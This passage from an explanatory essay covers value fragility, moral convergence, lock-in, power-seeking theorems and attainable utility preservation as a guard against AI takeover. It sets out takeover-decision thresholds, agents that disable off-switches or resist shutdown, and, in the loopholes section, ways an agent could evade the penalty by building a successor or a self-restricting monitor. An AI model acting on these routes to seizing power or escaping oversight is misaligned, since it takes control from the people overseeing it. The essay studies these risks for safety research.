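Forethought also doubts that the past shows as much progress as people think. People today judge history by modern values, so it tends to look like progress toward those values. If the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, prevailing values might now be more authoritarian, and people might well regard that as progress. This objection has limits, since people who escaped from slavery did not need modern values to prefer freedom. But it does make the apparent trend toward progress a poor guide to questions where nobody can experience both alternatives, such as how many people there should be.

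### How far human values differ

So far, the worry has been that humanity as a whole might make a mistake. Carlsmith raises the further possibility that no future could count as good by human standards, because people's standards differ too much. He points out that the argument from extremal Goodhart to value fragility isn't specific to machines. If an AI optimising for a slightly wrong goal leads to a worthless future, it's not clear why a person optimising for slightly different values wouldn't do the same.

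The worry combines two claims. The first is that agents with slightly different settled values would make futures that are nearly worthless to each other, if each optimised as hard as possible. The second is that people who start with slightly different values would still have different values after reflecting for as long as they liked. Either claim could be true without the other. People could all end up with the same fragile values, in which case they would want the same future. They could also end up with different values that are undemanding enough for them to live happily in one another's ideal futures. If both claims are true, most people would be very disappointed by what almost anyone else would do with the universe.

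Carlsmith's examples make this more than a theoretical possibility. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, whereas negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. The two groups have similar bodies, brains and habits of thought, and may read the same blogs. But given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer to leave it empty. The classical utilitarians might then split into factions with slightly different ideas of the most pleasant possible experience. People who mostly want good things for themselves and their families disagree in a simpler way, because each wants those things to go to different people.

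Carlsmith asks whether most humans are then "paperclippers" relative to one another. The same reasoning could make someone distrust her own future self, whose values will shift slightly after she reads a book or falls in love. She would conclude that the universe has a good future only if she becomes its dictator immediately. Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks a great many people would make a much better future than one full of paperclips, and he uses the regress to show that the fragility argument needs another premise about where it stops.

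Part of the answer may be that when humans disagree about values, a future shaped by one side usually still has some value to the other. For someone who thinks pleasure is a fifth of what matters, a hedonist's universe of mindless bliss would be a huge loss, but it would still have 20% of the value of her ideal, while a universe of paperclips would have none. Other human disagreements are more dangerous. If two people disagree about whether a certain kind of computer program is conscious, one of them might fill the universe with beings that the other regards as unconscious machinery. The size of the loss therefore depends on which question the optimiser gets wrong, and not only on how human the optimiser is.

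A commenter on Carlsmith's essay disputed the idea that adding agents with different values to the world is bad for those already there. If it were, human population growth would be bad too, because every newborn has different values and reduces everyone else's share of power. But few people would expect to be better off in a world of 800 million people than in one of 8 billion. The commenter acknowledged that AI systems might be different if they were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

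This is a good reason to think people can benefit from living alongside others with different values, but Carlsmith was asking about unchecked power. He points out that people today rarely have to find out what their neighbours would do as superintelligent dictators, because checks and balances limit everyone's power. He adds that a balance of power isn't enough for a good future, since a world divided between agents who want staples and agents who want drawing pins might contain nothing that humans care about.

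### Agreement, trade and modest wants

Good futures are rare among all possible futures, but that does not make them unlikely. Forethought observes that very few ways of arranging metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people set out to make them. People might also succeed in making a good future if they agreed on what it was and set out to make it.

People with very different outlooks already share some values, such as health, wealth and autonomy, and many of their moral disputes are partly about facts. For example, two people might disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle that sort of dispute by supplying better information.

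Forethought thinks these signs are misleading. Health and wealth are useful for almost any goal, so agreement about them reveals little about what people would do once they had plenty of both. Social pressure also makes people's values look more alike than they otherwise would. For example, the Mormon Church, under pressure from the United States government, gave up polygamy in 1890 after its president reported a revelation. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so values that are close together now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

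Even a perfectly reliable moral adviser would help only those who wanted its advice. Forethought imagines someone choosing a birthday present for her partner. She may suspect that, after countless years of reflection, she would see no justification for putting her partner's interests before a stranger's, but she will probably buy the present anyway. Politicians likewise tend to pick advisers who share their outlook, and to ask how to achieve their goals rather than whether those goals are right. In its 2026 paper, Forethought adds that a dictator who knew moral arguments would change her mind could make sure she never heard them.

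Forethought also presents a dilemma about the nature of morality. If moral realism is true, meaning there are moral facts that don't depend on what anybody thinks, reflection might lead people to the same beliefs, but the truth might be so strange that they wouldn't want to act on it. If realism is false, there are no such facts for people to converge on. Each person has to decide what counts as wellbeing, how to weigh one good against another, how much to trust her first intuitions and how far to let reflection change them. Forethought sees no reason why everyone should make the same choices.

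The dilemma is a convincing argument against expecting exact agreement. But people need exact agreement only if small differences in values lead to large losses of value. If Anna's ideal future was worth 90% of the maximum to Ben, and his was worth 90% to her, their remaining disagreement would hardly matter. So the argument that reflection won't rescue humanity relies on a claim like value fragility, which would need its own defence.

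People who disagree can also trade. In an example adapted from Forethought, two groups have equal power. One wants a common-sense utopia, and the other wants as much total wellbeing as possible. If they split 20 billion galaxies evenly, the second group achieves half of what it could have. If the first group instead takes the Milky Way and leaves everything else to the second, both get nearly everything they want.

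This works so well because the first group wants so little. Two groups that each want as much as possible of a different kind of pleasure cannot make such a bargain. If they divide the universe evenly, each gets 50% of its ideal, and if ten such groups divide it, each gets only 10%. They might do better by compromising. If both groups valued some third kind of experience at 80% of their favorite, they could produce it everywhere and get 80% each. How much trade can achieve therefore depends on whether good compromises of this kind exist, which nobody knows.

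Trade also gives nothing to beings without power unless someone with power cares about them. And people who can bargain can also make threats, for example by demanding payment for not creating suffering. Forethought nevertheless considers some form of trade or compromise the most likely route to a future with most of the achievable value. MacAskill, who was very doubtful that people would agree, once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it might be. This was a personal judgement, as were his later estimates. The arguments about convergence and trade persuaded him to raise the figure to nearly 10%, and he later settled on 5–10%.

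Greater wealth might also help, because people's selfish wants are easier to satisfy than their altruistic ones. Suppose a woman's satisfaction is the natural logarithm of the number of dollars she spends on herself, plus a millionth of a unit for every dollar she gives away. She would spend her first $1 million on herself and give away the rest, so with $1 billion she would give away 99.9%. In a civilisation with billions of times today's resources, most spending could therefore be altruistic even if people's altruism were weak.

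The world's billionaires do not behave like this. Forethought estimates that they give about $50 billion a year to philanthropy, or around 6% of their income, assuming a 5% return on their total wealth of $16 trillion. Some may be planning to give more later. More fundamentally, spare resources go to whichever wants are hardest to satisfy, and those might not be altruistic. People might want to collect galaxies, or to build endless shrines to themselves or temples to a god. Carlsmith adds that if easily satisfied wants would make humans safe for one another, it might be possible to give an AI easily satisfied wants too.

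### Values that depend on the path

Value formation is path-dependent when the values people end up with depend on the order of events. Two people who start with the same values can end up with different ones because they heard the arguments in a different order, chose different advisers or made different early decisions. People who hope for agreement through reflection usually assume that the order of events doesn't matter much. Path-dependent value formation is different from having a history-dependent preference. For example, a man whose upbringing made him a utilitarian may place no value on the past.

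Moral values may also have depended on the path history took. Forethought suggests that if the industrial revolution had happened in China, modern values might be less individualistic. Future technology would give people many more paths to choose from. Some people might stay much as they are, while others might upload their minds to computers and redesign themselves. They might also consult AI advisers with different training and personalities. A few ideas might be so persuasive that anyone who considered them would adopt them and then avoid any argument that could change their mind.

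Whether long reflection would remove such differences depends on how people accept new arguments. In a simple model, which is not from Forethought, two people each start with one argument for view A and one for view B. Each then accepts further arguments one at a time, and her final view depends on the share of her arguments that favour A.

In one version of the model, every new argument has a 60% chance of favouring A, whatever the person already believes. In the other version, the chance equals the share of her existing arguments that favour A, perhaps because she listens mainly to people who agree with her. Mathematicians call this second version a Pólya urn. The table gives the typical gap between the two people's shares, measured as the square root of the average squared difference.

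| What the next argument depends on | Gap after 100 arguments | Gap after 10,000 arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The merits of the two views | 7 percentage points | 0.7 percentage points |
| What the person already believes | 40 percentage points | 41 percentage points |

In the first version, the effect of early accidents fades. In the second, each person's share settles down, so she may feel she has reached a stable conclusion, but it could have settled almost anywhere between 0 and 100%. Giving both people more in common at the start helps only partly. If both begin with ten arguments on each side, the gap still settles at about 15 points. If nothing steadied their views, as in a random walk, they would drift ever further apart.

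Real reflection probably resembles each version in some respects. The first seems right for disputes about facts, where the evidence doesn't depend on what people believe. It's less clear what plays that role for values. Consistency is one candidate, but people can usually become consistent in more than one way. Someone who cares about dogs but not pigs could start caring about pigs or stop caring about dogs, and her choice may depend on whether she has just visited a pig farm or a dog pound.

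AI might remove some of these accidents. Forethought expects that people will eventually be able to run billions of simulated reflections, from different starting points and with different methods. In the second version of the model, any one reflection could end almost anywhere, but the average over very many reflections is 50% for both people. If they agreed to act on the average, the order in which they heard the arguments would no longer matter. Their starting points still would, because someone who started with three arguments for A and one for B would average 75%, and someone who started the other way round would average 25%. People would also have to agree on which simulations to include.

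Path dependence makes Turner's premise harder to interpret. Attainable utility is defined for a particular goal, and "what humans value" may not specify a single goal. Suppose people could end up with either of two sets of values, and the best future they could then build would score 95 by the set they ended up with but only 20 by the other. They would be pleased in either case, but their satisfaction would show only that they had done well by the values they now held. Moorhouse and MacAskill mention a more extreme case, in which people engineer themselves or their children to be highly satisfied with mediocre circumstances. Any society could make its future look excellent this way, so a useful test of whether people have created value can't rely entirely on the values they hold afterwards.

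### How a bad choice becomes lost ability

People might make a moral error, fail to cooperate or follow an unlucky path, and so waste most of what they could have achieved. This is not a catastrophe by Turner's definition as long as they can still change course.

Greaves distinguishes three things that humanity's "potential" might mean, and the third gives a definition of existential catastrophe close to Turner's. The first is the value of the best future that remains possible, but this hardly ever changes, since a freak quantum fluctuation could in principle undo even extinction. The second is the expected value of the future given how people will probably behave. The third is the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action, which is roughly humanity's attainable utility.

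Greaves rejects the third meaning because it leaves out some of the worst scenarios. A permanent global dictatorship is frightening because nobody expects its rulers to do what is best. But if we assume that humanity will follow the best course, we assume that the dictator will resign, so the dictatorship doesn't count as a catastrophe.

Turner's approach can deal with this example because attainable utility belongs to particular agents. The dictator can still achieve a lot, but her subjects have lost the ability to achieve almost any goal she opposes, so the takeover is an objective catastrophe for them. This reply doesn't work when a whole civilisation is contentedly making the same mistake, since nobody has taken anything from anyone. As with the looping civilisation, the expected value of its future may have collapsed while its attainable utility is still high. If a change in fashion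 caused the collapse, and we count that change as an event, it is an existential catastrophe by Greaves's preferred definition but not a catastrophe by Turner's.

Turner's other measure of power, based on the best plan an agent knows of, is less reassuring. If it has never occurred to anybody that digital beings might matter, people could carry out a plan to treat them well, but they wouldn't know to choose it. They may still know how to support moral inquiry and wait for the results, so they are not helpless. But their power to correct the error depends on keeping that inquiry going.

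Forethought defines lock-in as a civilisation's entry into a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave, or into a course of events leading to such a state. It considers lock-in this century at least as likely as extinction. In one of the two main mechanisms it describes, people use artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what human minds can, to enforce a constitution. Human officials die, change their minds or take bribes, but an AI can store copies of itself in many places and check its current goals against its original ones. It could therefore enforce the constitution long after everyone who wanted it had died.

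The other mechanism is the settlement of space. Forethought thinks a group could plausibly defend a star system against a much stronger attacker, because the distances are great and the defender could threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If so, the first division of the stars might last indefinitely, and so might the values of the groups that took part in it.

Lock-in turns a mistaken choice into a loss of ability once people can no longer reverse it. Suppose people adopt a constitution under which the future will be worth 40, when they could have had 100. While they can still repeal it, their attainable utility stays close to 100. It drops to 40 once AI systems begin to enforce the constitution against everybody, including people who have changed their minds. This can happen without anyone realising it. Greaves describes a dictatorship whose subjects go on hoping to overthrow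 it, unaware that its technology has made that impossible. She would prefer to say that the catastrophe took place when the dictatorship took over, and that discovering the truth would only be evidence of it. Attainable utility gives the same answer, because it depends on what people can do, whatever they believe.

Not every locked-in mistake would be an objective catastrophe. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a broadly liberal society that bans the most valuable goods because it considers them unnatural, much as most countries now ban many recreational drugs. If the ban were permanent, it would be a value-specific catastrophe for people who valued those goods, as the ban on public music was for the violinist. The example suggests that value-specific catastrophes could become more common as enforcement improves, though it doesn't refute Turner's claim that most human catastrophes are objective.

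A locked-in loss can also be very important without being large enough to count as a catastrophe. Forethought gives the example of a world government that would reduce the risk of extinction from terrorism this century from 1% to zero, but would permanently make the future 5% less valuable by restricting freedom and diversity. If a future with neither extinction nor the government is worth 1, the expected value is 0.99 without the government and 0.95 with it. Someone who cared only about preventing catastrophes would choose the government and make the future worse in expectation. This result depends on the loss being permanent. If the future lasts for 1,000 equally valuable centuries and people can dissolve the government after the first, the government reduces the total value by only 0.005%, and they should accept it.

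## Takeover, and preventing it without specifying human values

People might lose control of the future by adopting rules that nobody can repeal, or an AI might take control from them. According to Turner's catastrophic convergence conjecture, unaligned goals tend to make catastrophic behaviour optimal because they reward gaining power. If this is true, designers might prevent the worst outcomes by limiting how much power an AI gains, without first working out what people value.

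### The conjecture and its exceptions

Turner calls a reward function aligned if all its Blackwell-optimal policies do what people want. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal and stays optimal as the agent gives more weight to future reward. The conjecture concerns the effects of an AI's behaviour on people, regardless of what the AI intends. It applies to agents acting in the real world, so a program that plays perfect noughts and crosses is not a counterexample. Turner also considers only a single capable AI, not the risks from many people deploying such systems at once.

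He derives the conjecture from two claims:

1. If people still control the future, their long-term attainable utility is still reasonably high.
2. Realistically, an agent has reason to take control from people only in order to gain power for its own goal.

The first claim is about what people could achieve, though they might still waste the opportunity. The second explains why an AI could be dangerous without hating anyone. People own resources it could use, and they can switch it off.

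Turner allows for exceptions. If the best way to pursue an unaligned goal is to do nothing, the goal causes no catastrophe. A commenter noted that this depends on the AI's job, since a system for deflecting asteroids could kill everybody by doing nothing. A malevolent goal, such as harming people for its own sake, makes catastrophe optimal, but the harm is the aim and not a side effect of gaining power. An AI could also cause a catastrophe by accident, for example by mismanaging a power grid and triggering a nuclear war.

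Another commenter thought the wording of the conjecture invited a stronger reading than Turner intended. People teleported to the moon tend to die from lack of oxygen, but that doesn't mean they would survive if they had it. Similarly, power-seeking could be the reason unaligned goals lead to catastrophe, even if something else would cause one once designers removed the power-seeking. The commenter suggested a clearer version: for goals that aren't malevolent, if the optimal policy is catastrophic, power-seeking is the reason. Anyone who hopes to prevent catastrophe by removing the incentive to seek power needs something closer to the stronger reading.

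### Ogre and Giant

An asteroid reduces everyone's ability to achieve their goals, whereas a successful takeover increases one agent's. Turner explores this with two agents, Ogre and Giant, who have the same reward function, which rewards each for having power. Agents with the same reward function can still compete. For example, two agents who are each rewarded for drinking coffee will compete for it. Ogre and Giant could each achieve more of their possible goals if the other weren't using the resources, so each gains by removing the other. Most agents want things other than power, but they often need the same resources.

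In the earlier model of final options, suppose people control six of ten options and an AI controls the other four. Each side's goals give every option an independent, uniform value from 0 to 1, so people's expected attainable utility is 6/7, or 0.86, and the AI's is 4/5, or 0.80. If the AI seizes five of people's six options, its expected attainable utility rises to 0.90 and people's falls to 0.50. The AI gains much less than people lose because extra options are worth less to an agent that already has several. Returns might not diminish for an AI with a goal like making paperclips, since twice the resources would make twice the paperclips.

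An AI takeover is an objective catastrophe for the people who lose control, but not for the AI. The test is to hold someone's position fixed and vary their goals. Turner gives the example of someone who seizes another person's settlement, fortifies it and hires guards. The new owner could use the land to give the previous owner whatever she wants, but he might not. From her position, almost any goal that requires the land is now out of reach. After an AI takeover, people would similarly do badly at nearly every goal except the ones the AI happened to be pursuing, though someone who wanted only paperclips might be delighted if the AI was making them.

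### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner's second claim requires that taking control would serve most goals. Theorems by Turner and colleagues partly support this. One, described earlier, implies that at least half of the shuffled goals with a preference favour having more options. Another compares two actions, each leading to a region that the agent can reach in no other way. If the first action's region contains a copy of the second's, the first action is optimal for at least as many shuffled goals as the second.

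Thorstad explains the result with one of their own examples, in which an agent can enter a room on its left or right, or shut down permanently. Each room has two connected states. The agent can stay put in only one of the left room's states, but in both of the right room's. Going right therefore tends to beat going left, and both tend to beat shutting down.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) strengthened the result. In this example, the agent can remain in any of four states, only one of which is shutdown. If it maximises its average reward per step, at least three-quarters of the shuffled goals favour avoiding shutdown, up from the earlier guarantee of at least half. The proportion grows with the number of alternatives, so in the video game Pac-Man, dying immediately may be best under only one in a million reward functions.

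None of this proves that an AI would take over. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and Thorstad thinks the conjecture needs much more support. The argument for existential risk requires that many agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Shutdown avoidance explains why people might fail to stop an AI that was already trying to take over, but not why it would try. Power in Turner's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. For example, an agent that wants to save the whales gains power when it gets better at saving them.

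Thorstad also offers a counterexample called Dreamland. Suppose designers replace the shutdown state with a large network of states where the agent does nothing but count sheep and can never leave. If the network is big enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so the theorem implies that most shuffled goals favour entering it. This would mean that designers could make AI systems safe by telling them about Dreamland.

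The problem is that the result depends on how the modeller divides the world into options, as with the ten holidays discussed earlier. Suppose a patient agent with random goals can settle in one of three ordinary states or shut down. It prefers to shut down a quarter of the time. If Dreamland has 97 states with independent values, the agent prefers to enter it 97% of the time. But a sensible agent would probably see little difference between counting one sheep and counting another, and if it values all 97 states equally, the figure drops back to a quarter. Defenders of the theorems can reply that the options an AI gains by staying active are not like sheep, because a working AI can bring about really different futures. That seems right, but it relies on facts about what agents are likely to care about, not just on the number of states.

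Thorstad's third objection is that an agent acts on the goal it has. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, the best state on its left at 2 and the best state on its right at 1. It will shut down. It would go right if the 3 and the 1 were swapped, but that matters only if training could easily have produced the swapped version. Turner came to a similar view of the theorems' practical relevance.

Some people have tried to fill this gap with informal arguments about errors in training. Thorstad accepts that such errors happen, but denies that they are usually large enough to make an AI disempower people. An AI that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, yet it has no reason to disempower anybody. He also asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give every living person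 tumours to speed up research. It refused on moral grounds. This is some evidence that a capable system would not take such an instruction literally. But as the dispute over Barnett's argument showed, a good answer is weaker evidence of what a system would do than of what it understands.

### Goals drawn at random

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow examines instrumental convergence without assuming that agents collect reward step by step. He imagines an agent called Sia whose desires are random. How well each possible world satisfies her is independent of how well any other does. He proves that, for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second, even if one of them is seizing power.

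Biases appear when Sia has more than two acts available. Suppose one act has a certain outcome, while each of two others leads to one of four equally likely outcomes. None of the acts share outcomes, and the values of all the outcomes follow a normal distribution. Gallow's formulas imply that Sia will choose the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30% of the time, because averaging over four outcomes makes an extremely good expected value less likely. He also finds biases towards keeping her current desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds none towards the other means on Bostrom's list, such as gathering resources, and concludes that these biases give at best weak support for the prediction that superintelligence would cause an existential catastrophe.

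A critic objected to comparing only two acts at a time. Suppose Sia has ten complete plans, nine of which begin with improving her technology. She is equally likely to prefer either plan in any pair, but if all ten are equally likely to be best, she will begin by improving her technology nine times out of ten. Gallow acknowledges this sort of bias in the discussion of an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, but thinks another bias opposes it. An act that opens up more choices also tends to make the outcome less predictable, and Sia is biased against leaving things to chance. He doesn't know which bias would be stronger in a particular case.

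Another reader objected to the independence assumption because agents presumably value similar worlds similarly. Gallow replied that anyone who rejects his distribution should say which one they would use instead. That is a fair challenge to people who claim that "most goals" favour taking over, but it doesn't show that independence is a good model of the goals that training produces.

Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. This matters for safety because an AI with no tendency to preserve its goals would be much easier to correct.

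Tarsney partly defends the claim that power is a convergent means. He calls a means convergent, roughly, if a rational agent with randomly generated goals would be more likely than not to pursue it. He assumes that the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike and rules out no region of possible goals. Within this framework, he shows that power is convergent under several definitions, though to different degrees. His proof needs fewer assumptions about the environment than the earlier theorems, and it covers goals that aren't sums of rewards over time.

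But he also proves that no convergent means can rank every pair of options. A simple example, which is not his, shows why. One plan certainly leads to outcome A, and another gives an equal chance of B, C or D. If an agent values exactly one of the four outcomes, three of its four possible goals favour the gamble. If it dislikes exactly one and values the rest equally, three of its four possible goals favour the certain outcome. So without knowing anything about the agent's goals, we can't say which plan gives it more power.

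Tarsney thinks the prediction becomes more useful when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Suppose the agent values the best possible outcome at 1 and the worst at 0. A plan with a 95% chance of absolute power is then worth at least 0.95 to it, whatever its goal, so it will prefer that plan to any alternative worth less. An agent with more modest opportunities can't make such a simple comparison. Tarsney is also unsure whether designers will find it hard to remove undesirable tendencies.

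### Easy and risky takeovers

The same comparison helps explain what value fragility adds to the case for expecting a takeover. Yudkowsky's original argument is about what an AI would do with the world after taking it over. Carlsmith points out that if takeover is extremely easy, an AI may have reason to attempt it even if value isn't fragile. Suppose a future under human control would give the AI 99% of what it wants. If it can take over without risk, and by a method it doesn't object to, the last 1% may be enough reason to do so.

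An AI with good goals might take over too. Yudkowsky has described one approach to alignment as building a "Sovereign" that wants exactly what people would want after ideal reflection, and that optimises the galaxies without accepting human attempts to stop it. (Carlsmith's impression is that Yudkowsky considers this too difficult to aim for.) Building such an AI would solve value fragility, because its values would be exactly right, but it might still take over. Carlsmith adds that a sufficiently virtuous AI might refuse to take over in any circumstances, perhaps because it cares about fairness, legitimacy and pluralism.

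If takeover is risky, the AI's opinion of the human alternative matters much more. Let T be the value the AI places on a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of the best option that doesn't involve taking over. An AI that maximises expected utility will attempt a takeover if its chance of success exceeds (B − F)/(T − F). The table gives this threshold when T is 1.

| Value of the best alternative to the AI | Threshold if failure is worth 0 | Threshold if failure is worth −1 |
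|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 52.5% |

Value fragility could put an AI in the bottom row. If its values differ slightly from human ones, and people optimise the future as hard as they can, the result may be nearly worthless to the AI. A paperclip maximiser would value a universe of human flourishing as little as people would value a universe of paperclips.

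Carlsmith describes several ways the stakes could be lower. People might not optimise the future so hard, or might divide it among many groups. The AI might have short-term goals that it can best achieve by doing its job, or might object to some of what a takeover would require. If it needs allies, it may have to share the gains. Ten AI systems that each want as many resources as possible might get a tenth each, which would reduce T to 0.1. With B at 0.05 and F at 0, the threshold would rise from 5% to 50%.

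People could also raise B by promising to share resources with the AI. An AI that gets 99% of its possible value from a thousandth of the available resources would be in the top row if people reliably gave it that thousandth. Offering the same share to an AI whose utility is proportional to its resources would barely raise B. Either AI would have to believe the promise, so Carlsmith emphasises institutions and commitments that make it credible.

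### Penalising changes in ability

To apply any of these considerations, we need to know something about an AI's goal. Turner's conjecture suggests a different approach. If unaligned goals lead to catastrophe because they reward gaining power, designers could reward an AI for a task and subtract a penalty for changes in its power. Turner calls this attainable utility preservation. On Filan's podcast AXRP (2021), Turner gave the example of an agent that is told to cross a room but not told what it shouldn't break on the way.

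Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, start from the problem of a factory robot with a faulty reward function. If it goes to the wrong place, its designers can correct the function and send it back. If it breaks expensive equipment, the correction comes too late. The designers don't yet know the correct function, but broken equipment would interfere with many possible functions, and probably with that one too. So the agent receives a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random, and a penalty for changing its ability to achieve them:

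Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here s is the current state, a is the action under consideration, and ∅ is doing nothing. Qᵢ(s, a) is the agent's attainable utility for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible afterwards. R is the reward for the task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Dividing by the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅) makes the penalty independent of the units of reward.

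For example, suppose an agent has two auxiliary goals, on which it could score 10 and 8 if it did nothing. Walking through a vase would leave the first score at 10 but reduce the second to 2. With λ at 0.67, the penalty is 0.67 × 6/18, or about 0.22. If walking around the vase reduces the agent's task reward by only 0.1 and incurs no penalty, the agent will go around.

The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Suppose people are about to switch a robot off. Disabling the switch would raise the robot's attainable utility for almost every goal, compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would permit it.

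The baseline matters too. If the agent compares the world with its starting state, the formula may penalise it for the movement of a clock's hands. If it compares the world with what would have happened had it never acted, it may rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, collect its reward and then put it back to be destroyed. Turner and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that moment.

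However, a penalty based on a single step can underestimate how much power an action gains. Suppose people will switch the robot off unless it disables the switch within two steps. At the first step it could wait and disable the switch later, so disabling it immediately hardly changes how well it can pursue an auxiliary goal. If that goal gives 1 point for every active step and the discount factor γ is 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points and waiting is worth 249. The penalty before scaling is therefore 1, although the robot gains 250 compared with being switched off. An agent with a model of the world can avoid this underestimate by comparing what happens after several steps of inaction.

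### Experiments in small worlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested the method on five gridworlds, simple video-game levels made of square cells. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, returning a rescued vase to danger, and blocking a pallet on its way to someone. Turner and colleagues drew 30 auxiliary goals at random for each trial and compared several designs.

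| Design | Gridworlds passed | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 2 of 5 | Crate, person, off-switch |
| Full method, with a model of the world | 5 of 5 | None |
| Same penalty, without a model | 4 of 5 | Off-switch |
| Penalises only losses of ability | 4 of 5 | Off-switch |
| Compares with never having acted | 4 of 5 | Vase |
| Compares with the starting state | 3 of 5 | Off-switch, pallet |

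The full method had a large advantage because it had a perfect model of these tiny worlds and could plan nine steps ahead. It is more surprising that random goals worked at all, since none of them involved crates or people. When Turner and colleagues varied the number of goals, five were enough. They take this as evidence that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together. The penalty strength, λ, also had to be moderate. With λ above 1, the agent never finished a level by reaching its goal, because the penalty for losing its ability to do anything else exceeded the reward.

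In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved on to SafeLife, a game based on a grid of cells that live or die according to the number of living neighbours. The game has billions of possible states, and a small disturbance has many chances to spread. The agent got reward for creating or removing certain cells but not for leaving green patterns alone. Learning about random goals would have been too hard in such a large world, so Turner and colleagues had the agent explore at random and trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary goal. They compared the agent with one that learned by the same algorithm without a penalty.

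| Task | Reward compared with the ordinary agent | Damage to green patterns compared with the ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create grey cells among more green patterns | Lower | 63% |
| Remove red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Create grey cells while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

These are good results for an agent that had no information about the value of green patterns. But a much simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state prevented more damage in the second and third tasks, though the agent earned less reward. In those tasks the world changed only when the agent disturbed it, so differences from the start were a good guide to damage. When yellow cells kept appearing, the agent with the simpler penalty wandered around and usually got no reward.

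The method was also sensitive to its settings. Increasing λ too far made the agent stop moving, and using four or eight auxiliary goals did not improve results as Turner and colleagues had expected from the gridworlds. The penalty also did nothing to prevent serious mistakes while the agent was still learning. The experiments showed that the idea could work for small game-playing agents in the environments where they had trained, but they are much weaker evidence about an AI that could plan a takeover.

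### Loopholes for a stronger agent

In 2020, Turner considered how an agent far more capable than people might evade the penalty. Staying switched on seems a natural auxiliary goal, because accumulating resources or resisting shutdown would make the agent better able to survive. But the agent could build a machine that watches it and restricts it whenever it appears to be trying to survive. Its measured ability to survive would then stay constant while it gained as much power as it liked for its real task.

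Turner's answer was to use the task itself as the auxiliary goal. An agent that seeks power in order to make more paperclips can't become better at making paperclips without its ability to make paperclips increasing. The revised penalty ignores the reward the agent gets immediately and counts only increases in what it could achieve later:

Penalty = λ × max(gain, 0) / (V(s) − Q(s, ∅))

The gain is the difference between the agent's expected attainable utility after the action and after doing nothing. V(s) is its attainable utility now, and Q(s, ∅) is its attainable utility if it first wastes one step. For example, if wasting a step lowers attainable utility by 0.1, an action with a gain of 0.05 has a penalty of λ/2. Turner expected this scaling to help with a very powerful agent, for which even a dangerous plan might change attainable utility only slightly. In the gridworld with the off-switch,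 the agent now resisted correction only if λ was 0.125 or less, whereas the original version without a model did so at any value up to 1.

He suggested starting with a large λ and lowering it until the agent did something useful. This avoids catastrophe if the formula gives every catastrophic plan a much larger penalty than the most drastic plan people would actually want, perhaps ten times as large, but it is hard to know whether the formula meets this condition.

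A critic named Ofer first pointed out a way around the penalty, and the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong set it out in detail. The agent could build a second agent with the same goal and have it limit the first one's future actions. It could design the second agent so that its own prospects are the same whether it keeps building or pauses, which makes the gain zero at every step. Once the second agent exists, the first can do nothing forever and incur no penalty, while the second pursues the goal without limits. Armstrong concluded that the method fails if an agent can arbitrarily restrict its own future actions. Turner largely agreed. He had not found a design without this incentive, but he hoped for one because people had fixed earlier problems that seemed fatal.

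*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) addresses how to choose λ. It replaces the attainable utilities with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusts λ while the system is running. It uses conformal methods, statistical techniques for keeping an error rate near a chosen level, and guarantees a limit on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. A simple rule of this kind might raise λ by 0.95 after each bad outcome and lower it by 0.05 after each acceptable one. If λ stays within bounds, about 5% of outcomes in the long run will be bad.

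This is useful for errors that people can notice and survive. It offers little protection against takeover, because one successful takeover would end people's ability to make further adjustments. Someone also has to decide which outcomes are undesirable, so this version needs more information about human preferences than random auxiliary goals do.

### Displacing people without gaining power

One of Turner's readers worried that a powerful agent might avoid objective catastrophes and still take control from humanity. It would look for the plan that best served its goal, and that plan might be as bad for people as possible without counting as an objective catastrophe. A takeover increases the agent's own abilities, so a rule against destroying most agents' abilities might allow it, depending on how designers counted agents.

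Turner replied that he wasn't proposing to give an AI the goal of avoiding objective catastrophes. He meant the concept to help explain why catastrophes happen. Attainable utility preservation instead limits the agent's own gain in power. This answers the objection for ordinary takeovers, because an AI that took control from people would usually gain resources and freedom from interference, which would increase the penalty.

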